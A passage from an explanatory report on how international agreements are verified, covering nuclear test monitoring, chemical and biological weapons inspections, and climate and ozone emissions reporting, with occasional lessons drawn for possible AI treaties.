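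That summer and autumn, each country also measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) describes these Joint Verification Experiments as a chance for nuclear experts to assess methods of measuring yield. The United States favoured a method that placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. The method required people and equipment at a rival's test site, while a seismometer could be thousands of kilometres away. The two sides then agreed on detailed verification rules, and in September 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

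The years of doubt probably did little military harm. Both sides could test larger weapons until the limit took effect in 1976. The United States used the time to test warheads with yields roughly two to seven times the limit, and American officials assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. Either side would have learned little from a later test of 170 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle was the administration's opposition to further limits on testing, and that its supporters exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured such a ban, but the geological evidence supports their account of the yields.

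### A worldwide network with a lower limit

While governments argued, seismologists prepared to monitor a complete ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Over the next two decades, its members designed a network and ran large trials in which stations around the world sent recordings to common data centres. The trials let them find faults before any government had to depend on the system. Daley regards the group as evidence that rivals can test monitoring methods together before they agree on a treaty, though negotiators on AI could not wait 20 years.

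The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 used many of the group's ideas. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified it, and Tonga ratified it in July, according to CTBTO's *Press Releases*. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

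The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities working, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Different facilities record shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-pitched sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

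The network can detect explosions anywhere in the world of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. It detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a later speech by the head of the organisation, contrasts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years before the treaty with fewer than a dozen announced ones in the 30 years since. The network does not explain all of this decline, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it was built up. But a government planning a test of several kilotons now has good reason to expect that others will find out.

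Below 500 tonnes, the network still records many events, but analysts cannot always tell what caused them. The treaty provides other tools for these cases, including consultations and on-site inspections, but none will be available until the treaty enters into force.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. In 2019, American officials had said that China probably carried out several nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but they did not conclude that it had broken its commitments. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the new accusation as the first direct American claim that China had violated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China has signed but not ratified. China called the claim groundless and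 said that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

Floyd initially said that the network had found nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Eleven days later Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for anyone to identify their cause from that data alone. Floyd's first statement therefore had not ruled out a Chinese test.

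The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR also found a signal. Its wave pattern could have come from an explosion, but a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in a recording from only one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports NORSAR's estimate that an explosion with this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes. It also notes that the CTBTO's estimated locations were well over 100 km from the test site.

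The United States says China muffled the explosion through *decoupling*, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in salt had reduced the apparent yield of one test by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, the factor would be about 20 to 40. If the 2020 event was a decoupled nuclear test rather than an earthquake, its true yield could have been between about 60 and 600 tonnes.

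The American government may have other evidence, but Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw declined to say whether it did, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government had confirmed the accusation by mid-February.

More sensitive analysis would not necessarily settle the matter. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for signals resembling those of earlier events in the region, a method that can detect signals ordinary processing misses. The search found 30 events in three days. The official bulletin had listed only one of them, which was too strong to have been the alleged test. Most of the 30 occurred at times that suggested mining or other industrial work.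 Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and analysts would still need to check the automatic results. A lower detection limit would also leave monitors with many more harmless events to explain.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China for an explanation and then request an inspection near the source of the signal. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised for such inspections in a CTBTO exercise in Namibia, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Inspectors need to arrive soon after a test because some of the most revealing radioactive gases decay within days or months, but Washington made its accusation more than five years after the event.

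An undetected test this small would have some military value. The National Academies report concluded that explosions below 100 tonnes could help a state check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones. Explosions between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help it improve some weapon designs. Suspicion of such tests may do more damage than the tests themselves. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russia's defence minister then proposed that Russia prepare to test as well. Osugi warns that if the United States resumed explosive testing, the nuclear powers' voluntary halt could collapse.

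The United States is also trying to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded the results with seismometers, infrasound sensors and gas samplers (NNSA, 2026). The data should improve US detection, but other governments will still have to decide how far to trust US conclusions.

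### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

Monitors on another continent cannot detect a store of nerve agent, so the Chemical Weapons Convention relies much more on visits. It has been in force since 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites and watch weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

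As with nuclear safeguards, hidden stocks are much harder to rule out than declared stocks are to check. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors could have correctly measured every tonne Russia declared and still missed a few grams in an undeclared laboratory.

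If one party suspects undeclared activity at a site, the convention lets it demand a short-notice *challenge inspection*. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the OPCW can launch one within 12 hours and the accused state cannot refuse. The state can, however, cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what inspectors may see. It can also delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. This compromise protects secrets, but four and a half days may be long enough to remove a small quantity of evidence.

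No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. Members may rarely have had suspicions serious enough to justify one, or the threat of inspection may have deterred cheating. But a government that strongly suspects a breach also has reasons to hold back. It might have to reveal intelligence to justify its choice of site, the accused could demand an inspection in return, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused could present this as proof of innocence. Each state may therefore prefer to leave the most powerful tool unused, and after many years without a request, making one will seem unusually hostile.

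In Syria, inspectors did find evidence of violations. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission removed them within a year, which greatly reduced what Syria could use. But OPCW experts soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chlorine and sarin.

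For most of the next decade, other governments knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not make Syria correct it. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the United Nations Security Council. In 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention, including its vote. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the OPCW then said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

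The convention stayed in force through over 11 years of doubt about Syria's hidden stocks. Nearly all other states remained members, perhaps because they gained little from chemical weapons of their own. The failure did the most harm to the victims of the later attacks. In the terms Coe and Vaynman use, detection was good enough to reveal cheating, but the punishment was too small to stop a government that believed it was fighting for its survival.

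### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, has no body like the OPCW. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Members have also agreed to report each year on laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody routinely checks the reports that others submit.

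Western governments accepted this partly because they expected to lose little if others cheated. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. American officials thought that biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and that nuclear weapons would deter others from using biological ones. They also knew that a comprehensive inspection system would be very difficult to negotiate with Moscow.

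The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. Its scientists developed weapons from pathogens including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised suspicions the following year, but the Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, which showed that the anthrax had spread through the air.

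An international inspection in 1979 could have found this evidence much earlier. Instead, other governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but never opened its main military biological sites to them.

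The convention survived this violation too, although it had failed to stop by far the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other members escaped the worst consequences of their mistake because no state used these weapons in a major war. That was fortunate, but it does not show that the arrangement was adequate. If war had broken out in the 1980s, the Soviet Union might have had weapons against which its enemies had no defence.

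In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues emphasise its concern about companies' proprietary information, and Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. American officials argued that the protocol would expose secrets without making them much more confident of catching a cheat. Both objections had some force, because a small group can grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment that makes vaccines or beer. But visits could have raised the risk for a state planning a programme as large as the Soviet one.

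Without inspectors, members also have no good way to clear a state of a false accusation. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. Most governments did not find the accusation credible, but neither accused country could answer it with findings from a trusted international inspectorate.

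Governments reopened the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Its topics include compliance and verification, and a review conference is due by 2027. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. According to Daley, the convention still had no standing verification system as of August 2026.

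### How governments decide what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that monitoring technology alone cannot settle whether verification is adequate. Scientists can establish how small an explosion their instruments can detect, how often the instruments give false alarms and how hard it is to hide a test. These facts narrow the range of reasonable positions, but governments still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

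Opponents of the treaty can argue that a state could hide a large test by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. If a state could always muffle an explosion by a factor of 40, it could in theory hide a 20-kiloton test beneath the network's 500-tonne limit. Supporters can point to the size of the cavity required. Kitov estimates that even a one-kiloton test would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a 20-kiloton test would need a cavity more than 100 metres across. The state would have to dig out almost 700,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention and then prevent radioactive gas from leaking through cracks.

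They may also disagree about what monitors need to catch. In 1999 an American official described the presidential standard as identifying hidden explosions of about "a few kilotons", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A three-kiloton test muffled in rock would look like an explosion of 75 to 150 tonnes, which the worldwide network cannot guarantee to detect. Near a known test site, however, seismologists can compare a signal with recordings of past tests, and Liang cites an estimate that this can reveal explosions of a few tonnes. So the same instruments could be adequate for watching Lop Nur but not an unexpected location, and they could never prove that nobody had conducted the smallest tests the treaty forbids.

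Even if Gallagher is right, some standards are more sensible than others. A sensible standard depends on how much a rival could gain from undetected cheating. Small errors in measuring the yields of Soviet nuclear tests were tolerable by that criterion, but the gaps in the biological weapons ban were not, because they left room for a huge secret programme. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where opponents could cite every conceivable way of hiding a training run to argue that an agreement is unverifiable. Some of those objections would be right, and negotiators would need a way to identify them.

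The record also gives some support to demanding stronger verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each main type of nuclear agreement, while several weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, so the strongest systems may look somewhat better than they are. Baker also finds that each of these strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Governments may therefore be able to start with modest checks and strengthen them later, although members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not managed this in half a century.

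The high verification scores of START I and New START come from *Trust but Quantify*, in which Wan, Miars and colleagues compare 31 arms control agreements in a database at Uppsala University. Each agreement's verification provisions have a score from 0 to 100, based on six variables.

| Variable | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many ways of checking compliance there are | 2.0 |
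| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether the parties or an outside body do the checking | Lower |
| National technical means | Whether the agreement provides for satellites and similar instruments | Lower |

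START I scored highest at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, so negotiators tend to provide more verification where the danger is greater. But there are large exceptions, such as the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory. It scored 36.47, more than the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics, and note that agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification than those between two.

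The scores depend on the chosen weights. For example, one treaty might score 80 for access and 20 for independence, and another 40 and 90. The first leads by 60 to 57 if access counts twice as much as independence, but the second leads by 65 to 50 if they count equally. Wan and colleagues let readers change the weights in an online tool, which helps, but with any weights the scores measure a treaty's written provisions, not how well the treaty works. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although it lets members inspect any station on the continent at any time. New START scores nearly as high as START I, although its inspections stopped years before it expired.

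Wan and colleagues think that, for AI, reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks would be more feasible than deep access to companies' systems. The biological weapons ban shows the risk of relying on reports alone, because the Soviet government ran its weapons programme for years while telling other members that it had none.

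## How climate and ozone agreements check what countries report

Climate and ozone agreements also depend on what governments report, and neither sends inspectors to search for hidden factories. But the gases they cover spread through the atmosphere, so scientists in other countries can sometimes check the reports by measuring the air. How well this works depends on the gas and on how officials arrive at their figures.

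### Calculating emissions

No government measures the carbon dioxide from every chimney and exhaust pipe. Officials calculate most of it from fuel use:

emissions = fuel burned × emission factor

The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide that one unit of a fuel releases. Suppose a country burns 100 million tonnes of coal a year and its officials assume that each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they report 240 million tonnes. If the coal contains more carbon than they think and the true factor is 10% higher, the country emits 264 million tonnes, which is 24 million more than it reported.

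The same mistake distorts the trend much less. If the country cuts its coal use by 10%, both the reported and the true emissions fall by 10%. But a government could fake a 9% cut by switching from a factor of 2.64 to 2.4 while burning as much coal as before. Reporting rules therefore require a government to recalculate emissions for earlier years when it changes its method.

China's coal shows how large these errors can be. In 2015 Zhu Liu and colleagues tested samples from the country's biggest mining areas and found an emission factor about 40% below the international default. They also estimated that China had used about 10% more energy than its national statistics showed. The two errors partly cancelled, and the researchers' estimate of China's total emissions in 2013 was 14% lower than other prominent estimates.

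Outsiders can check fuel figures quite well. The fuel a country burns should roughly equal what it produces and imports, minus what it exports or adds to its stocks. Its trading partners keep their own records of the imports and exports.

Methane emissions are harder to check because much of the gas leaks. Officials usually estimate emissions by multiplying the number of wells, valves and pipelines by an average leak rate, but a few faulty sites can release a large share of the gas. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used ground and aircraft measurements to estimate that the American oil and gas industry emitted about 60% more methane than the government's inventory showed.

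There is dispute even over which carbon absorbed by forests counts as the result of human activity. Many governments count all the carbon that trees absorb on land they manage, while most global scientific models treat part of it as natural. The two methods give totals that differ by several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, without any misreporting.

### Kyoto's penalties and the Copenhagen dispute

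The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Each country filed an inventory of its emissions every year, and experts from other countries reviewed it. If a government failed to correct a poor estimate, the reviewers could replace it with a cautious one, so that the government gained nothing from the mistake.

Kyoto also had a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30% of it, so a country that emitted 10 million tonnes too many would have to make up 13 million. The branch could also bar a country from trading emissions. It barred Greece in April 2008 because the Greek system for preparing inventories did not meet the rules, and readmitted Greece that November after the government fixed the system.

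The committee had little power over a country that was willing to leave. Canada's emissions were far above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it never faced the penalty. The United States had never ratified the protocol, and China, as a developing country, had no limit. Igor Shishlov and colleagues later found that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their limits, although nine did so only with credits or allowances from elsewhere. Some of the limits were easy to meet because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed after 1990. Downs and colleagues would expect a perfect record to reflect easy limits like these.

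By the Copenhagen summit of 2009, China was the largest emitter, and the United States wanted outsiders to be able to check what China was doing. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. Checking this promise requires good figures for the economy as well as for emissions. If output doubled over that period and emissions rose by 14%, emissions per unit would fall by 43%. If officials overstated output in 2020 by 10%, the cut would appear to be 48%.

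Chinese negotiators saw outside checks on measures that China paid for itself as an intrusion on its sovereignty. The American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, replied that without transparency the United States would not support a plan to raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries. On the last day, President Obama reached a compromise with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would check their own measures, report on them every two years, and accept "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected their sovereignty.

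### What reviewers may do under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular reporting to almost every country and dropped Kyoto's penalties. Each government chooses its own target and, under Article 13, must publish a biennial transparency report on its emissions and its progress toward that target. Experts review the report, and other governments can then ask questions in a public session. The article requires this process to be facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive.

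The first reports were due by the end of 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states could choose whether to file. By November 2026, 140 parties (about 70%) had filed. There had been 112 expert reviews, and 80 parties were going through the public stage, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's UN climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, which governments did not adopt. (UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, whose secretariat runs the system.) Reviews have sped up, as there had been only 50 by the end of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026).

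China is among the countries that have accepted a review. International experts met in September 2025 to examine its first report, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025). The review was centralized, meaning that the experts work together from documents and do not visit the country. This is far less than an inspection, but more than China wanted to accept in 2009. The promise not to punish anyone probably made the review easier to accept.

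That promise also limits what reviewers can conclude. Many countries have promised a larger emissions cut if they receive money or technology from abroad. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells reviewers to let each country judge for itself whether it has received enough. If a country decides that it has not, reviewers normally do not assess its progress towards the larger cut. They also may not use a government's projections to judge whether it is on course. Reviewers could therefore find a report complete and consistent even if its own projections showed that the country would miss its target.

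The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee, though it cannot impose penalties. The committee can take up a case on its own initiative if a government files no report, but it needs the government's consent to discuss "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report. In May 2026 the reviewers and the committee were still working out which inconsistencies would qualify.

*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a paper from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round of reviews "a solid start". It found the reviews constructive, but governments and campaigners paid far less attention to the public sessions than the system's designers had hoped. This is a serious weakness, because a government that faces no penalty has little to fear from a bad report except embarrassment, which depends on other people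 paying attention.

The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the underlying climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that President Trump sent no delegation to Antalya. In 2025 the government missed the deadline for the annual inventory it owed under the convention, and the public saw the figures only because an environmental group obtained them through a freedom-of-information request. Outsiders can still estimate American carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, but they can no longer hold the United States to its target, which it has abandoned.

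### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test of self-reporting, because scientists can measure global emissions of the gases it bans without relying on governments. These gases damage the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Governments report each year how much of these gases they produce, import and export. One of the most important was CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. The protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

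CFC-11 comes from industry, not nature, and sunlight destroys it slowly in the upper atmosphere. Scientists can therefore work out how much the world emits from how quickly the amount in the air changes:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

In about 2015, the air contained roughly 5,600 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). If the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, about 97 gigagrams of it break down each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 43 gigagrams in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 54. A fall of 30 gigagrams would mean emissions of 67.

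In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated global emissions of the banned gas from measurements at remote sites around the world. Emissions averaged 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 from 2014 to 2016. Annual emissions had therefore risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams, or about a quarter.

Before blaming anyone, the researchers had to consider innocent explanations for the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. Changes in air circulation could have slowed the destruction of the gas. Simulations using real weather data showed that this might account for up to half of the apparent rise, but not all of it. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the figures. The researchers expected leaks from demolished buildings to appear first in rich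 countries, but American emissions were falling.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. After 2012, autumn air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that contained more industrial gases from eastern Asia also began to contain more CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it.

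A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. The researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to China to pick up pollution from particular regions. They then used weather data to simulate where each plume had come from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. They estimated that eastern China had emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

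Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. If changes in the atmosphere made that rise look larger than it was, by as much as the highest estimate in the 2018 simulations, eastern China could account for all of it. Otherwise, a large part came from somewhere else, and nobody has located the source. Few stations are close enough to trace emissions from Africa, South America or much of Asia.

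The measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* recounts that the campaign group sent investigators to China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers. Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal production sites. No public evidence shows that the central government ordered the production or knew its scale. More likely, companies broke Chinese law and the authorities were slow to catch them.

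Global emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10, about their level before the rise. Eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, less than its average for 2008–2012, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The protocol imposed no penalty on China. Publicity and the government's own good reasons to enforce its ban seem to have been enough. Some of the illegal gas is still in foam and will leak for decades. Estimates of the extra amount stored range from 90 to 725 gigagrams.

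### HFC-23, a discrepancy that has lasted

The Montreal Protocol has done less well with HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 does almost no harm to the ozone layer, but over a century it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Factories can destroy it by burning it at high temperature. In 2015 China and India, which together made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22, began programmes to destroy the gas.

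Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. But air measurements showed that emissions had risen, reaching a record 15.9 ± 0.9 gigagrams in 2018. Since 2020, an amendment to the protocol has required its members to destroy as much of the gas as practicable. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) found that emissions had fallen from a peak of 17.3 ± 0.8 gigagrams in 2019 to 14.0 ± 0.9 in 2023, but were still about five times what governments' reports implied.

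Measurement error cannot explain so large a gap, but investigators cannot find the cause from a global total alone. Some factories may be running their destruction equipment badly or not at all, and others may be making HCFC-22 that nobody has reported. Investigating CFC-11 was simpler because almost any new production broke the rules. Companies can still legally make HCFC-22 as a raw material for plastics, so investigators have to find out what each plant does with its waste. That requires instruments at or near the plant, and the plant's owner or the government may refuse them.

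### Comparing national inventories with the air

Scientists would find it much harder to catch a government that understated its carbon dioxide emissions. Plants and soils absorb and release more than ten times as much carbon as fossil fuels emit, and the amounts vary with the weather. That variation easily hides a 5% error in one country's inventory. Measurements of the air have been more useful for methane and for industrial gases with no large natural source.

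Britain and Switzerland regularly compare their emissions inventories with atmospheric measurements. British scientists found that the official figures for HFC-134a, a gas used in car air conditioners, were too high. Officials had assumed that drivers refilled leaking systems more often than they did. The government, which had no motive to exaggerate its emissions, revised the estimate.

Satellites can now find large methane leaks at individual sites. The UN Environment Programme alerts the governments and companies concerned, but no treaty obliges them to reply. In 2024 the programme reported that only about 1% of its alerts had produced a proper response. A year later the figure was 12%.

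A few governments pay for most of the instruments. An American agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, runs the network that detected the rise in CFC-11, and Gelles and Friedman report that the Trump administration has cut support for research into global warming. In a draft, UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2026), negotiators in Antalya expressed concern about threats to long-term observation networks and declining support for them. If those networks shrink, governments will have to rely more on one another's unverified reports.

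### Carbon credits and what would have happened anyway

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody avoided emitting or removed from the air. A company or country can buy credits to offset its own emissions. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the project that sold them.

Suppose a developer protects a forest and predicts that people would otherwise have cleared 1,000 hectares. Satellites show that they cleared 300, so the developer claims credit for saving 700. But if people cleared 400 hectares in similar forests with no project, the project probably saved only 100, and six-sevenths of its credits represent no saved forest. People can therefore agree that 300 hectares were cleared and still disagree about how many credits the project earned.

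Thales West and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for 26 forest projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. In the 18 projects where they could compare results with the developers' forecasts, only about 6% of the expected 89 million credits corresponded to real reductions. Verra, which certifies most credits of this kind, disputed the choice of comparison areas. It has since changed its rules so that developers no longer choose their own deforestation forecasts, which suggests that the criticism had some merit.

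In the widest review, Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies of more than 2,300 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions. The projects had issued almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits at the time.

| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
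| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

HFC-23 projects did best partly because a factory can measure how much gas it burns. But a factory could also produce more waste gas in order to burn it. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) examined Russian projects that earned Kyoto credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. All the projects increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra. Even if they measured the gas they destroyed accurately, they could have earned credits for emission cuts that hadn't happened.

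A bad credit does more harm than no credit. If a power company relies on 700 credits of which only 100 are real, it emits 700 tonnes that it might otherwise have cut, while the credits save only 100 tonnes. The company has reported honestly, and the forest developer may have too.

### Misreporting, honest error and weak targets

Governments need to know why an emissions figure is wrong, or why emissions have not fallen, before they can choose a remedy. The figure may be wrong because somebody lied or because officials made a mistake. If the figure is accurate, emissions may not have fallen because the target was too weak.

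Misreporting calls for independent measurement and investigation. A country's report can be false without its national government knowing, for example when a foam maker hides its CFC-11 from local inspectors. More detailed reporting forms would not help in that case, because the company would leave the gas off those too.

Honest error is probably much more common in climate reports. By June 2026, 91 developing countries had filed their first ones. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many of them say they rely on a few trained officials and on foreign consultants, so they lose much of their expertise when a few people leave. They also complain that international funding arrives slowly and usually covers a single project. Steady money and training would improve these reports more than penalties, which might lead a government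 to hide its gaps or stop reporting. But under a lenient system, a government with something to hide can also claim to be short of staff.

The largest failure in climate policy is that governments' efforts are too small, which better monitoring would not fix because governments already report those efforts accurately. Current pledges would cut global emissions by only 6% between 2019 and 2035, according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026). PINA's *Climate transparency shows progress but global action falls short* (2026) reports that 61 of the first 137 countries to file, with about two-thirds of global emissions, had made progress towards their targets. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that even if countries keep their pledges, the UN expects the world to warm by 2.6°C this century,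 0.3°C more than it estimated a year earlier.

The Paris Agreement relies on governments to raise their targets as they see what others are doing. Stiell (2026), the head of the UN climate secretariat, argues in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming. The agreement has probably helped, but Stiell also notes that more than 90% of new renewable power projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. Countries would have built many of them anyway, so it is hard to know how much the reporting system has contributed.

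### When late discovery is good enough

Scientists published evidence of the new CFC-11 emissions about five years after they began, and traced them to eastern China a year later. By then the extra emissions could have totaled about 78 gigagrams (six years at 13 gigagrams a year), or 1.4% of the CFC-11 in the air. Another year of delay would have added about 0.2 percentage points.

The total amount of the gas in the air kept falling throughout the episode. About 2% of it disappears each year, one of the scientists told the Associated Press (2018), and that loss was larger than what the illegal producers and old foam together were adding. Scientists do not expect the episode to have a major effect on the recovery of the ozone layer, but they would have expected one if the production had continued for decades.

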